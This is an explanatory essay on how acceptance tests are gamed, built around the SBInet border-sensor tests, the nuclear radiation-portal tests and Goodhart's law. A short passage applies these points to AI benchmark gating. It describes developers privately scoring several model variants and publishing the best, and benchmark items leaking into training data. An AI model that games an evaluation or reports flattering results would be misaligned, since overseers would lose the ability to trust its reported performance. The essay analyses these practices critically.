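# How acceptance tests and AI benchmarks are gamed

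## What acceptance tests decide and how they can be gamed

An acceptance test determines whether an organisation buys, deploys or releases a system. A ministry ordering radios, a city ordering buses and a company about to publish an AI model must all commit themselves before users have used the system for years. So they run the system under a sample of conditions and compare the outcome with a threshold, the score or number of failures that separates a pass from a fail. Each item of the test, with its inputs, its steps and the result the tester expects, is a test case. A pass is useful only to the extent that performance on the test cases predicts performance in use.

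The United States Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.302 General* covers testing of the first article, an early example of a product that the supplier submits for approval. The test ensures that the contractor can supply a product that meets the contract's requirements. Before ordering it, the contracting officer must consider its effect on cost and delivery, the risk of going without it, and cheaper ways to get the same assurance. Because buyers have to pay for testing, they may not do enough of it.

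Much of the testing of a new system happens during development, when engineers look for faults while there is still time to fix them. Qualification and acceptance tests, by contrast, support a decision. Qualification tests show whether a system meets the requirements set for its use. Acceptance tests, in the narrow sense, come afterwards, when the buyer checks what the supplier has delivered. For example, an army helmet design must pass a first article test before production starts, and each batch then goes through a lot acceptance test, as the National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) explains. In the broader sense, either kind is an acceptance test if a purchase depends on its result.

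A programme that has not looked hard for faults during development finds them in the test that was supposed to confirm there were none, when the delivery date is close and most of the money has been spent. *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000), a study by GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, found that commercial firms used testing to expose problems earlier than the defence programmes GAO visited.

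### Who runs the test and who wants a pass

The buyer normally sets the requirements, and either side may run the test. The Federal Acquisition Regulation provides for both arrangements and requires the buyer to state in advance what characteristics the first article must have. In practice the supplier often does more than run the test. SBInet was a network of radars, cameras and ground sensors for the border with Mexico. GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (2010) reports that in all four stages of testing up to and including system acceptance, the contractor performed the test and the government's programme office witnessed it. The contractor also wrote the plans and test cases for the qualification tests, which the office reviewed. Border Patrol agents, who would use the system, took charge only in a user assessment and in the operational test planned for after acceptance.

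This division of labour makes sense because the firm that built a system knows it best. But that firm also wants to pass. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.209-3*, a standard contract clause, a contractor whose first article fails pays for every further test.

The buying office's interest is less obvious. In the long run it wants the truth, but in the short run it has promised a system by a certain date, and a failure means delay, more spending and awkward questions from the legislature. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) describes Pentagon programme managers and their industry counterparts as equally dismayed when realistic testing shows that a weapon is not ready for combat. POGO is a campaigning group and was defending the Pentagon's independent test office against proposals to rein it in, so this is an advocate's account. But the conflict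 of interest it describes can exist without bad faith. A wrong pass mainly harms the soldiers or border agents who get the equipment, and they don't sign the test report.

### Six ways to game a test

Gaming is any change to a test, an entry or a scoring rule that raises the chance of passing without making the system fitter for use, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition disregards intent because intent is hard to establish and does not matter to whoever relies on the system. An engineer who skips a step because they are tired leaves the same gap in the evidence as one who deletes it to cheat. The definition also covers repairing a faulty step that was failing sound systems, since the repair raises the chance of passing without changing the system. Calling a change gaming therefore does not in itself blame anyone, and any judgement of the testers has to take their explanation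 into account.

To illustrate the main forms of gaming, suppose a housing authority wants to buy 10,000 smoke alarms. Its tester fixes an alarm to the ceiling of a closed room, releases smoke in the far corner, and records a failure if the alarm hasn't sounded after 60 seconds.

The tester can change the test cases or the steps. For example, if a smoke alarm stays silent, the tester might decide that the smoke drifted oddly, move the source directly under the alarm and record a pass. Each change may have a reasonable justification, so several can accumulate before anyone objects. The SBInet office did object, telling its contractor that rewritten procedures appeared designed to pass the test.

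Somebody can also leak the test cases beforehand. The supplier learns that the smoke will come from smouldering cotton and adjusts the sensor to cotton smoke. The alarm then does well in the test room but is no better above a burning chip pan. Suppliers are entitled to know that the alarm must detect smoke within 60 seconds, but the test is compromised if they also know the particular cases used to check this.

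The authority can change the threshold or the scoring rule. After poor early results, it might extend the time limit to 90 seconds or count a faint chirp as an alarm. There can also be defensible statistical reasons for changing a threshold, as when the Pentagon went from allowing no penetrations in 20 shots at a helmet to allowing 17 in 240. People can then disagree for years about whether the new test is weaker.

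A supplier can game a test without changing it, by repeating it or choosing among entries. For example, the supplier could build five slightly different alarms, try each in the test room and enter the one that did best. Contract rules leave some room for second attempts. Under the federal clause, a contractor facing a retest makes any necessary changes or repairs, or selects another first article. If the contractor found and fixed a fault, the retest is a fair test of a better product, but if it only picked another unit, it gets a second chance to pass by luck.

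A supplier can also submit test units that differ from the ones people will use. For example, it could hand-pick the sensors for the test units and fit a cheaper part in the 10,000 units that go to the flats.

The last form concerns tests that compare a new product with existing ones. Suppose a new alarm must beat the ones already on the ceilings. The tester collects greasy old alarms with weak batteries from kitchens, and the new model wins easily. The tester has weakened the baseline, perhaps only by taking whichever alarms were easiest to reach.

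### The chance of passing

Some of this damage can be calculated. Let p be the true failure rate, the share of trials that the system would fail if testing under the same conditions went on for ever. The plan runs n trials and allows at most c failures. The chance of exactly i failures is C(n,i) pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to place i failures among n trials. The chance of passing is the sum of these terms from no failures up to c:

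$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} C(n,i)\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose the housing authority tests ten alarms and allows one failure, and the true failure rate is 10 per cent. The chance that none fails is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. The chance that exactly one fails is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 0.387. The chance of passing is the sum, 0.736, so alarms that fail to sound in one fire out of ten would pass the test almost three-quarters of the time.

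Repeating the sum for every value of p and plotting the results gives the plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve, which shows the chance of passing at each true failure rate. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of an engineering handbook from NIST, the United States standards institute, calculates the curve for 52 trials with three failures allowed.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
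|---|---|
| 1% | 0.998 |
| 3% | 0.930 |
| 5% | 0.739 |
| 7% | 0.502 |
| 10% | 0.223 |
| 12% | 0.115 |

The curve falls gradually as the failure rate rises, with no sharp cutoff between good and bad products, so the test can make two kinds of error. Consumer's risk, which the National Research Council calls the government's risk, is the chance that a bad product passes. Producer's risk is the chance that a good product fails. Both can be calculated only after someone decides which failure rates count as bad and good. If the buyer in NIST's example regards 10 per cent as bad and 3 per cent as good, the consumer's risk is 0.223 and the producer's risk is 0.07. If the buyer regards 5 per cent as bad instead, the consumer's risk from the same test is 0.739.

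Allowing one more failure in an acceptance test can nearly double a bad system's chance of passing. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for military testers, gives the example of a 50-trial plan in which a 10 per cent failure rate is good and 20 per cent is bad. If the plan allows six failures, the consumer's risk (the chance that a bad system passes) is 0.103 and the producer's risk (the chance that a good system fails) is 0.23. If it allows seven, the consumer's risk rises to 0.19 and the producer's risk falls to 0.122. A supplier can reasonably ask for the higher limit, because it spares a good system an undeserved failure about one time in nine. Reducing both risks at once requires more trials.

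Truett also shows how a strict plan can create pressure for a retest. Suppose the contract permits a 10 per cent failure rate and, to be safe, the buyer allows only two failures in 50 trials. A supplier whose system fails 5 per cent of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 0.541 chance of passing. If it fails the test, it has good reason to complain and will ask for a retest.

The arithmetic of another go is short. If a system passes one run with chance q, it fails that run with chance 1−q and fails k independent runs in a row with chance (1−q)ᵏ. So:

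$$P(\text{at least one pass in } k \text{ runs}) = 1-(1-q)^{k}$$

With q = 0.2 and k = 5 this comes to 0.67, so a system that should fail four times in five will probably pass at least once in five attempts. Under Truett's stricter plan, which has a consumer's risk of 0.103, the bad system has about a 0.42 chance of being accepted if the supplier may try five times and report the best result. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. A unit with a broken sensor fails every time, and submitting five near-copies of one design helps less than the formula suggests. The formula is close when the outcome depends on chance, such as which units the tester draws. A buyer can correct for repeated runs only if they know how many there were.

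Allowing extra failures or extra attempts changes the curve, but anyone with the full record can recompute it. Rewritten steps, leaked cases and specially built articles are worse because they change p itself, which calculation cannot correct. The formula then correctly describes how a prepared article performs on prepared cases, but running more of these trials will not show performance in ordinary use.

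### Goodhart's law

The general statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984, first published in 1975) reviewed the trouble British monetary authorities had with a system of control they adopted in 1971. The original wording of Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

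*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. Its model could describe any acceptance test: a regulator cannot observe the true goal, so it admits whatever scores above a threshold on a proxy. In the regressional form, the score is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck, as when a supplier enters the best of five alarms. In the extremal form, selection favours extreme cases in which the score no longer tracks the goal. For example, an alarm sensitive enough to go off in two seconds also goes off for toast, so the tenant takes it down. In the causal form, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between score and goal. In the adversarial form, another party with different goals breaks it. Only the adversarial form needs an opponent, which is another reason to leave intent out of the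 definition of gaming. The paper adds that the size of these effects depends on how much effort goes into optimising the proxy. A test on which little depends may therefore stay informative for years.

### Learned systems and benchmark gating

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that programmers write by hand. During training, software adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the system's outputs fit the examples or score well. An engineer can learn a lot about a pump from its drawings, but nobody can work out how a learned system will behave from its settings in the same way, so evaluating it depends more on tests. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. For example, a program might give a model 500 mathematics problems, check its replies against an answer key and report the share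 it got right. Benchmark gating means making a release, a purchase or a legal permission depend on such a result. The benchmark is then an acceptance test, and when a developer gates its own release, the supplier, the tester and the judge may all work for one company.

The acceptance formula only partly applies to benchmarks. Truett warns that it assumes a task repeated under the same conditions, with every sample drawn from one population. Five hundred problems would meet that condition if they were drawn at random from the work users will bring, but people who build benchmarks more often collect whatever problems they can find and grade. The problems also stay the same from one model to the next, and once public they can end up in the next system's training data, whereas shots fired at one helmet don't affect how the next one performs. Under the federal clause, a contractor pays for each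 repeat of a first article test, but an AI developer can privately score several variants of a model and publish the result it prefers.

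## The SBInet border sensors and test steps rewritten during the test

SBInet was supposed to let Border Patrol agents watch long stretches of the US border from a control room. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started the wider Secure Border Initiative in November 2005. In September 2006 its border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), hired Boeing to design, build, test and maintain the network. Radar on towers would detect movement, and sensors in the ground would pick up footsteps and vehicles. An operator would then point a camera at the spot, identify what had set off the alarm, and send agents if necessary.

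CBP bought the network in stages. The first, Block 1, would go to two Border Patrol stations in Arizona, Tucson and Ajo, which together covered 53 of the 1,989 miles of the southern border. DHS had already accepted a 28-mile prototype that Boeing finished eight months late and that did not fully meet expectations. The programme office therefore needed convincing tests of Block 1, but its schedule left little time for them.

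Boeing tested Block 1 in stages. Integration tests, from June to October 2008, checked that the parts worked together. Component qualification tests, from October to December, checked nine components, including the radar and the ground sensors, against their requirements. System qualification tests in December 2008 and January 2009 checked the whole network against its requirements. Border Patrol agents tried the system that spring, and acceptance tests at the Arizona sites were to follow. GAO approved of testing progressively larger parts of the system, though it had complained in 2008 that Boeing began joining components before anyone had tested them individually.

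The programme office reviewed Boeing's test documents and sent witnesses to the tests. It doubted the quality of the documents and asked an independent verification contractor to assess them. Some of the most damaging evidence about the tests comes from that contractor.

### What GAO audited

In an audit published in January 2010, GAO checked ten test plans (nine for components and one for the system) for seven elements recommended in professional guidance. It also checked a random sample of 60 of the 251 component test cases, and all 12 system test cases, for items such as the objective and the inputs. Finally, it went through the logs of the tests Boeing's staff had run and counted the procedures the testers had changed.

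Testers departed from the approved text in all 12 system test cases and in 211 of the 299 component cases in the logs, which is 72 per cent of the total (223 of 311). The logs contain more component cases than the plans because Boeing ran some of them several times and added or dropped others. The 72 per cent includes every kind of change, so it doesn't measure how often testers weakened a test. Some testers corrected the colour of an indicator light or added an instruction to click "OK", while others rewrote a whole procedure.

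Flaws in the plans and test cases help to explain why testers departed from the written steps so often. Eight of the ten plans had no procedure for changing a test once it had begun. The plan for the centre that monitors the network and its security matched 28 of its 100 requirements to the wrong test cases, so a tester could run those cases correctly without checking the requirements. From the sample, GAO estimated that 97 per cent of component test cases listed their steps in order, but only 32 per cent gave the necessary inputs (with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 21 to 42) and only 37 per cent fully described the equipment and conditions (26 to 47). All 12 system test cases contained every element that applied to them, but testers still had to change each one.

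### Two altered test cases

One log that GAO reproduces is from a test of whether workstations in the network centre locked themselves when nobody was using them. In the written test, the operator had to open the settings, confirm in steps 8 to 11 that the screen saver was on, had the right name, required a password and started after the right interval, then leave the keyboard untouched for 15 minutes and check whether the screen had locked. During the test, the operators struck out steps 8 to 11, replaced them with two pages of handwritten steps, and added requirements to the list that the test case was supposed to verify.

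GAO rightly offers this as an example of a significant change. The printed page also shows why somebody wanted to change the procedure. The objective was a lock after 20 minutes, the success criterion was a lock after 15, and step 11 required the operator to confirm a setting of 180 seconds, or three minutes. If the success criterion was right, a correctly configured workstation would fail step 11 and one wrongly set to three minutes would pass it. The second workstation would also pass the waiting test, because an operator who first looks after 15 minutes cannot tell whether the screen locked 12 minutes earlier.

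So this test did need repair, but correcting one number would have taken one line, and the operators wrote two pages. The added requirements could either make a case stricter or let a single demonstration count as evidence for more items on the list.

The radar test case is harder to defend. It was part of testing for the remote terminal unit, a device that collects data from a tower's sensors and sends it to the operators. According to the independent verification contractor, testers cut the radar's scan time and narrowed the scan area to a small spot chosen in advance. They ignored everything outside that spot and used the result to pass the test case. The contractor cited this as an example of testers changing a procedure to get a pass sooner.

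The change may have been innocent, since one small area might be enough if the case was only meant to show that the unit could relay a detection. But a radar on the border has to watch the whole area around its tower whenever it is on. A unit that loses data when detections arrive from many directions, or a radar that reports blowing trees as people, could pass the narrow version and fail the original. Someone who saw only the word "pass" would not know which version the testers had run.

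In another case from the same unit's tests, an operator crossed out the step confirming that sensor detections had arrived and wrote by hand that nobody had tested those sensors. The note is honest and makes the gap visible to anyone who reads the log, but the requirement remains unverified.

### Passing a test and qualifying a system

In April 2009 the programme office wrote to Boeing to complain about the system qualification tests. It said that the test cases had needed significant rework while they were being run, and that the changes appeared to be designed to pass the test rather than to qualify the system.

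A system passes a test by producing the results written in the procedure. Passing qualifies the system, meaning it shows that the system meets its requirements, only if a system that fell short would probably have produced different results. If a tester rewrites each failed step until it succeeds, any system will pass, whether or not it meets its requirements.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the loss exact:

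$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

The last fraction is the buyer's odds, before the test, that the system is good. The fraction before it is the factor by which a pass should multiply those odds. In the NIST plan described earlier, a product that fails 3 per cent of the time passes with probability 0.930, and one that fails 10 per cent of the time passes with probability 0.223. The ratio is about 4.2, so a buyer who began with even odds between those two products would be about 81 per cent sure, after a pass, of having the better one. If the testers edit failed steps until they succeed, both probabilities approach 1 and so does the ratio, which leaves the buyer at 50 per cent even after a pass.

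### The requirements moved as well

Rewritten steps can keep a test from checking a requirement properly, and a customer can also drop the requirement entirely. A second GAO audit, published in May 2010, tracked the Block 1 requirements from October 2008 to September 2009, a period that included the qualification tests and many of the reruns.

At the start, the programme office had 69 operational requirements for the two Arizona sites, describing what agents needed. Engineers had broken these down into 97 requirements for the system and then into 1,286 for its components. By September 2009 the office had removed 281 of the component requirements, leaving 1,005. It had also granted waivers or deviations for another 125, leaving 880, about 32 per cent fewer than at the start. Both let the customer accept a product that misses a requirement, but only a deviation requires the supplier to fix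 it later.

Some of the requirements that were relaxed or removed mattered for guarding a border. The ground sensors were supposed to tell people, vehicles and animals apart, but the ones Boeing was going to install could only detect possible vehicles. The radar was supposed to tell people from vehicles and could not. The office granted deviations for both. It also removed a requirement that the system keep detecting people crossing if a single piece of equipment failed.

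Officials told GAO that they planned a waiver or deviation for each of three more requirements that the equipment did not meet. Users judged the daytime cameras ineffective for identifying people beyond 5 kilometres, when the requirement was 10. The laser range finder worked to less than 2 kilometres against a requirement of 10, and the radar reached 10 kilometres against a requirement of 20.

The fall from 1,286 requirements to 880 exaggerates how much the office gave up. Officials said some of the requirements were duplicates or badly written, and removing a duplicate doesn't change what the system has to do. They attributed a significant number of the removals to a decision to use an existing DHS network instead of one designed by Boeing, and GAO gave the office credit for that decision. The deviations for the sensors and radar are more revealing than the total, because in those cases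 the equipment fell short and the customer changed its requirements.

In November 2008, the month before the system qualification tests began, the office also relaxed the thresholds for the three measures it considered critical.

| Measure | Original threshold | Revised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting an item of interest | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of correctly identifying a detected item | 95% | 70% |
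| Share of required time that the system is working | 95% | 85% |

An "item of interest" is anything crossing the border that agents would want to know about, and identifying it means correctly classifying it as a person, a vehicle or something else. The system can only identify what it has detected, so the chance of doing both is the detection rate multiplied by the identification rate. That chance was 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, under the original thresholds and 0.70 × 0.70, or 49 per cent, under the revised ones. GAO could therefore report that DHS would accept a system that identified fewer than half of the items of interest crossing the border. The 49 per cent is the minimum for acceptance, and Block 1 might have done better.

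Lowering the third threshold from 95 to 85 per cent raised the permitted downtime from 18.25 to 54.75 days a year, excluding planned maintenance. If the first two thresholds apply only while the system is running, and people cross at the same rate when it is down, it has to identify only about 42 per cent of them over a year (0.49 × 0.85).

The initiative's executive director said that officials had set the original figures with a limited understanding of what agents needed. That is plausible, since 95 per cent is the kind of target people set before they have looked at the equipment, but it doesn't show that 70 per cent was enough. Programme officials agreed that performance at the new levels fell short of expectations, and the director said that any further changes would wait until agents had used the system in the field.

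### The replies

The programme office and Boeing had an unwritten understanding that testers could correct typing errors, insert missing steps and make technical adjustments if Boeing's testers, Boeing's quality assurance officer and a government witness all agreed before anyone ran the altered step. GAO read the logs and found that the testers generally followed this rule, which counts in their favour.

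CBP conceded that the changes were excessive, but described those in the system tests as largely "procedural steps" that "did not affect the verification activity". This reply does not cover the radar case or the workstation log, which both came from component tests. It is also hard to reconcile with the April 2009 letter, in which CBP's programme office had complained about those system tests.

Boeing responded at a congressional hearing on 18 March 2010. Nextgov's *Watchdog criticizes Homeland Security's IT management of border initiative* quotes Roger Krone, who ran the Boeing division responsible, as saying that "we didn't have the test procedures right to begin with". He added that the customer had not defined the initial requirements well. Chris Carney, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said he did not care who had signed off on the changes.

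A good deal of evidence supports Krone's account. The workstation test contradicted itself, and most of the sampled test cases omitted their inputs. Programme officials told GAO that because requirements were ambiguous, testers had rewritten steps to fit their own interpretations. GAO accepted in June 2010 testimony that unclear and unverifiable operational requirements had contributed to the rewriting. But Boeing had written the procedures, so if they were wrong, it was correcting its own mistakes hurriedly, during a test it needed to pass.

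The testing was rushed. The government gave up its contractual right to a review period for one test plan, and the test went ahead before the programme office had reviewed the plan. The office also skipped some dry runs, which are rehearsals that show whether a procedure works before the formal test. Dry runs would have caught many of the faulty steps. But dry runs are risky if suppliers rehearse on the real test items, as happened with the radiation portals.

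### When a change is a correction

The broad definition of gaming covers repairs to faulty steps, so telling a correction from a weakened test requires another criterion. GAO's standard is that testers should run approved procedures as written and make any change under a documented quality assurance process. Such a process would have helped SBInet, and hardware programmes have detailed rules for controlling these changes. But the content of a change matters more than the process, because three people can sign a bad change as easily as a good one.

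A tester should rewrite a step only if the step itself is faulty, and should be able to identify the fault without mentioning how the system performed. For example, a rewrite is justified if step 11 specifies three minutes and the success criterion specifies fifteen. If the radar did not detect the target in the north-west corner, that is a test result, and removing the corner from the test removes evidence of the failure.

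After the change, a system that breaks the requirement should still fail. This condition matters most and follows from the fraction in Bayes' rule. A real correction makes a good system more likely to pass and leaves a bad system with little chance of passing. Replacing three minutes with fifteen in step 11 does this, since the right machines now pass and the wrong ones fail. Shrinking the radar's scan to a chosen spot helps only a system with a weakness outside that spot, because a radar that works everywhere would have passed anyway. Testers may relax a step that went beyond the requirement, but they have to check the requirement itself to decide whether it did.

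Testers also need to look for faults in steps that the system passed, which are easy to overlook because nobody complains about a step that succeeds. Suppose a test contains ten faulty steps, five that fail sound equipment and five that pass unsound equipment. Testers who examine only failures will correct the first five and leave the rest. Each correction will be right, but the revised test will still let unsound equipment through. These testers would miss a fault like the 15-minute wait in the workstation test. After any honest repair of a procedure, testers should therefore check earlier passes that relied on the same wording.

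When testers rewrite a step, the record should keep the original step, its result, the new step and the reason for the change. SBInet's handwritten logs kept some of this information, which is why GAO could count the changes. If testers cannot run a step, the record should list the requirement as untested, even if the test passes overall.

Finally, the person who approves the change should have time to think about it and nothing to gain from a pass. Two of SBInet's three approvers worked for Boeing. The third was a government witness at the test site, where the schedule was slipping, and no written rule gave that witness grounds to refuse. An unwritten rule allowed "technical adjustments", and a complete rewrite can be accepted as one if nobody objects. The programme office eventually objected in a letter sent about three months after the first round of system tests finished.

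### Defects, users and cancellation

The altered tests still found serious faults. During the first round of system qualification, a circuit breaker kept tripping when the radar dish turned too far, workstations crashed, towers swayed too much in bad weather, the radar showed things that were not there, and camera images were blurred. In February 2009 a DHS review board postponed installing equipment on the towers because of these five problems. CBP later cited the faults its tests had exposed as a sign that the testing worked, and it was right to the extent that the tests, even with rewritten steps, were more than a formality.

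It is less clear how thoroughly engineers fixed the faults. They added software to reset the tripping breaker remotely, so a maintenance crew didn't have to go to the tower, but this did not fix the cause. They were still testing a proper solution in October 2009.

Testers and engineers recorded 1,333 defects between March 2008 and July 2009. The number still open rose from 24 to 240, with a peak of 330 in March 2009. GAO took this as a sign that the system was not maturing. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because more testing finds more defects, and the open count jumped from 105 to 233 in the month when component testing ended and system testing began. It also fell after its peak. The more serious problem was that nobody had assigned a priority to 801 of the 1,333 defects, so the programme office could not say how many of the open ones would matter to agents in the field.

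Border Patrol agents tried Block 1 between 27 March and 3 April 2009, in good weather, and compared it with the prototype and with the truck-mounted radar and cameras they already used. They liked the new software display, which they considered a significant improvement on both. But they found that the Block 1 cameras had half the range of the ones on the trucks and that the video quality was inconsistent, and they had doubts about the accuracy of the radar. Programme officials attributed some of this to the agents' unfamiliarity with the system. The Border Patrol answered that the agents had experience with the older equipment and had received two days of training on the new system. The exercise was not designed as a test against requirements, but CBP learned from it that the new system was in some respects worse than what agents already had, which the qualification tests had not shown.

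In January 2010 the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a reassessment of the whole programme. Nextgov reported that by the March hearing Boeing had received about $615 million under the contract, and that the Secretary planned to freeze spending beyond the two Arizona sites until the reassessment was finished. DHS ended SBInet as originally conceived in January 2011. GAO called the decision prudent. It listed poor test management among the weaknesses behind the Secretary's concerns, along with delays, shrinking capabilities, weak oversight of the contractor and the lack of an economic case for the system.

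## Radiation portals tuned on the test materials

CBP, the border agency that hired Boeing for SBInet, also screens cargo for smuggled nuclear material. Trucks entering the United States drive through a portal monitor, a pair of tall panels that measure radiation. In the 2000s CBP's panels used polyvinyl toluene, a plastic that detects radiation but cannot identify its source. Highly enriched uranium can set off the alarm, and so can granite, cat litter or ceramic tiles. A truck that triggers an alarm in this primary screening goes to secondary screening, where it passes through another portal and an officer tries to identify the source with a shoebox-sized handheld detector.

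The handheld detectors are small and can miss or misidentify material deep inside a container. The innocent alarms also take up a lot of staff time. Defense Daily reported that 100 officers at Long Beach, California, working over three shifts, dealt with 400 to 600 a day.

In 2005 the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO), a new part of DHS, took over development of a replacement, the advanced spectroscopic portal. Different radioactive materials emit radiation at different energies. The new portal measured those energies and compared them with a library of known signatures, so that one machine could both detect and identify a source. DNDO hoped it would miss fewer threats and stop fewer loads of tiles. GAO estimated that each new portal would cost about $822,000 over its life, against $308,000 for a plastic one.

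### What depended on the test

In July 2006 DNDO awarded contracts to Raytheon, Thermo and Canberra. DNDO's director told Congress that the first awards came to about $45 million and that the total could reach $1.2 billion if the government took up every option (Oxford, 2007, *The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office Cost-Benefit Analysis for Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Monitors*). Nearly all the money therefore depended on a later decision to buy. In October 2006 Congress barred full-scale purchases until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the portals would bring "a significant increase in operational effectiveness", a phrase it did not define. DHS scheduled the certification for 26 June 2007 and wanted 225 portals in place by the end of 2008.

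GAO had already criticised DNDO for assuming in its cost-benefit analysis that the portals would detect 95 per cent of threats, although tests of prototypes in 2005 had not shown this. Oxford replied that DNDO had run the 2005 tests only to choose between manufacturers. He said the proper comparison with the old equipment would come from the tests then under way at the Nevada Test Site.

### The Nevada tests of 2007

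Most of what is publicly known about those tests comes from a series of GAO reports and testimonies titled *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*. In one of them, GAO officials Aloise and Rhodes (2007) described the test plan and its results to Congress that September. Testers drove containers of radioactive material through three new portals and four plastic ones to compare CBP's existing arrangement with two alternatives, using the new portals only for secondary screening or using them for both stages. The standards institute NIST calculated how many times each container had to pass through for the results to be statistically useful.

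DNDO began with dry runs that, among other things, checked the portals' software against "representative test materials" and let the contractors improve their software and hardware. In the dress rehearsals that followed, the test team observed the portals in representative scenarios, collected sample data and looked for likely mistakes in data collection. During the tests, the contractors stayed on site to repair their machines when the test director asked and to monitor data quality. Staff from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did the same for the plastic portals.

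The formal tests followed in February and March. Phase 1 was the acceptance test, with 15 to 60 runs of each test. DNDO told GAO several times that the report to the Secretary would include only Phase 1 data. Phase 2 was for writing the Phase 1 report. Phase 3 covered a wider range of materials, with only 1 to 10 runs of each test, to give the software developers data on known weaknesses. Under DNDO's plan, Phase 3 would not support the decision to buy.

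During Phase 1, experts from Sandia National Laboratories also ran what DNDO called special tests. They used 12 combinations of threat, masking and shielding material that differed from those in the other tests. Shielding absorbs radiation from a threat, while masking hides it behind radiation from something harmless. Neither the contractors nor the people operating the tests were meant to know what was in the containers. DNDO first told GAO about the special tests on 30 May 2007, after it had scored the formal tests.

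### What GAO found

Almost all the materials in the formal tests, and most of the combinations, were identical to ones the contractors had already measured in the dry runs and dress rehearsals. The contractors had used those measurements to adjust their software. Aloise and Rhodes called the method biased because a portal at a real port would be very unlikely to scan a threat its makers had prepared for so exactly.

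The masking materials were also too weak to show where the portals would start to fail. Scientists from the Department of Energy's laboratories had told DNDO this in November 2006, after reading a draft of the plan. They said the proposed materials did not emit enough radiation to hide nuclear material in a shipping container, and that much stronger loads regularly passed through foreign ports. DNDO rejected their suggestion to add more difficult materials because it could not obtain them before the June deadline.

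The comparison with the old system had a different fault. When a handheld detector identifies a threat or gives an unclear reading, CBP officers must send the data to the agency's laboratory scientists for advice. DNDO planned to follow CBP's procedures as far as possible, but it left this step out of its formal tests. The handheld detectors were therefore tested without the experts who normally help interpret their readings, which could explain some of the new portals' apparent advantage.

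The special tests could have shown how the portals handled unfamiliar material, but they had flaws too. DNDO had not consulted NIST on how many runs the tests needed, so GAO could not judge the statistical significance of the results. The blind tests used new combinations of nuclear materials, but the contractors also used some of those materials to calibrate the portals every day.

### DNDO's defence

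DNDO defended its choice of masking materials by saying that they matched the average emissions of cargo at the New York Container Terminal. Such materials are suitable for testing how the portals handle ordinary trade, but a smuggler can choose which cargo to hide behind and would do better to choose a strong emitter. Energy Department data showed that a significant share of the cargo at one European port, some of it possibly bound for the United States, emitted more radiation than the average load that sets off an alarm.

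DNDO officials added that the masking materials were never intended to show the limits of the portals. However, DNDO's plan for the special tests described the Nevada tests as designed to measure "capabilities and limitations". Oxford had told Congress in March, while the tests were running, that strong natural radiation could mask nuclear material and that this was an unresolved problem for primary screening. By using weak masking materials, the tests therefore left out a difficulty that the office already knew about.

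DNDO's wider defence of the tests had more support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program*, DNDO strongly disputed GAO's criticisms, and DHS convened an Independent Review Team to examine them. The team found no bias in the test results, though it described some of the testing as "not ideal". Sandia also concluded that DNDO's assessment was not biased, and said it had seen no data suggesting that anyone had inappropriately manipulated the portals' performance.

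GAO replied in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008) that Sandia was talking about the data, whereas GAO had objected to the methods. Both can be right. If a pupil sees the exam paper in advance and scores 95 per cent, the marking can still be honest, and checking it will not reveal the problem.

The reviewers nearly agreed that the test had been developmental. The Independent Review Team thought that was the right description, Sandia acknowledged in its report that one aim was to improve the software, and Aloise and Rhodes had called it a developmental demonstration. Letting contractors adjust their machines is normal in a developmental test. DNDO's mistake was presenting the result as the main support for certification.

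### The Phase 3 report

At the September 2007 hearing, after GAO had criticised Phase 1, Oxford said that the Secretary could also use the Phase 3 results, which reversed DNDO's plan. DNDO's report on Phase 3 later recommended that the Secretary consider the results because they gave "relevant insights", but did not specify them.

GAO objected mainly that DNDO's report drew firm conclusions from very few runs. In one test a portal identified the source 34 per cent of the time, but the uncertainty ranged from about 10 to 65 per cent. Another portal identified it half the time, with a range of about 15 to 85 per cent. The report showed these ranges in its graphs but left them out of the text. Even a perfect record proves little over a few runs. A portal that identifies a source only 60 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance (0.6⁵) of getting five out of five.

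Small samples also make different machines look alike. DNDO repeatedly described the three manufacturers' portals as "statistically indistinguishable", which a reader could easily take to mean that they performed equally well. With so few runs, the tests could have missed a large difference between them. The comparison with handheld detectors had the same problem. The handhelds identified one type of source about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for a portal. GAO thought the difference might be due to chance for three of the five types of source, though it did not claim that the two devices were equally good.

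Some of the conclusions also depended on conditions that DNDO's summary did not mention. DNDO reported that the new portals' detection limits were at least as good as those of the plastic ones, but that finding came from tests with a single source material. With some other materials the plastic portals appeared to do better, and moving the same source to another place in the container changed the comparison. DNDO also reported that the new portals identified sources inside "almost all but the thickest shielding configuration tested", but according to the test plan, all of the shielding in Phase 3 was light.

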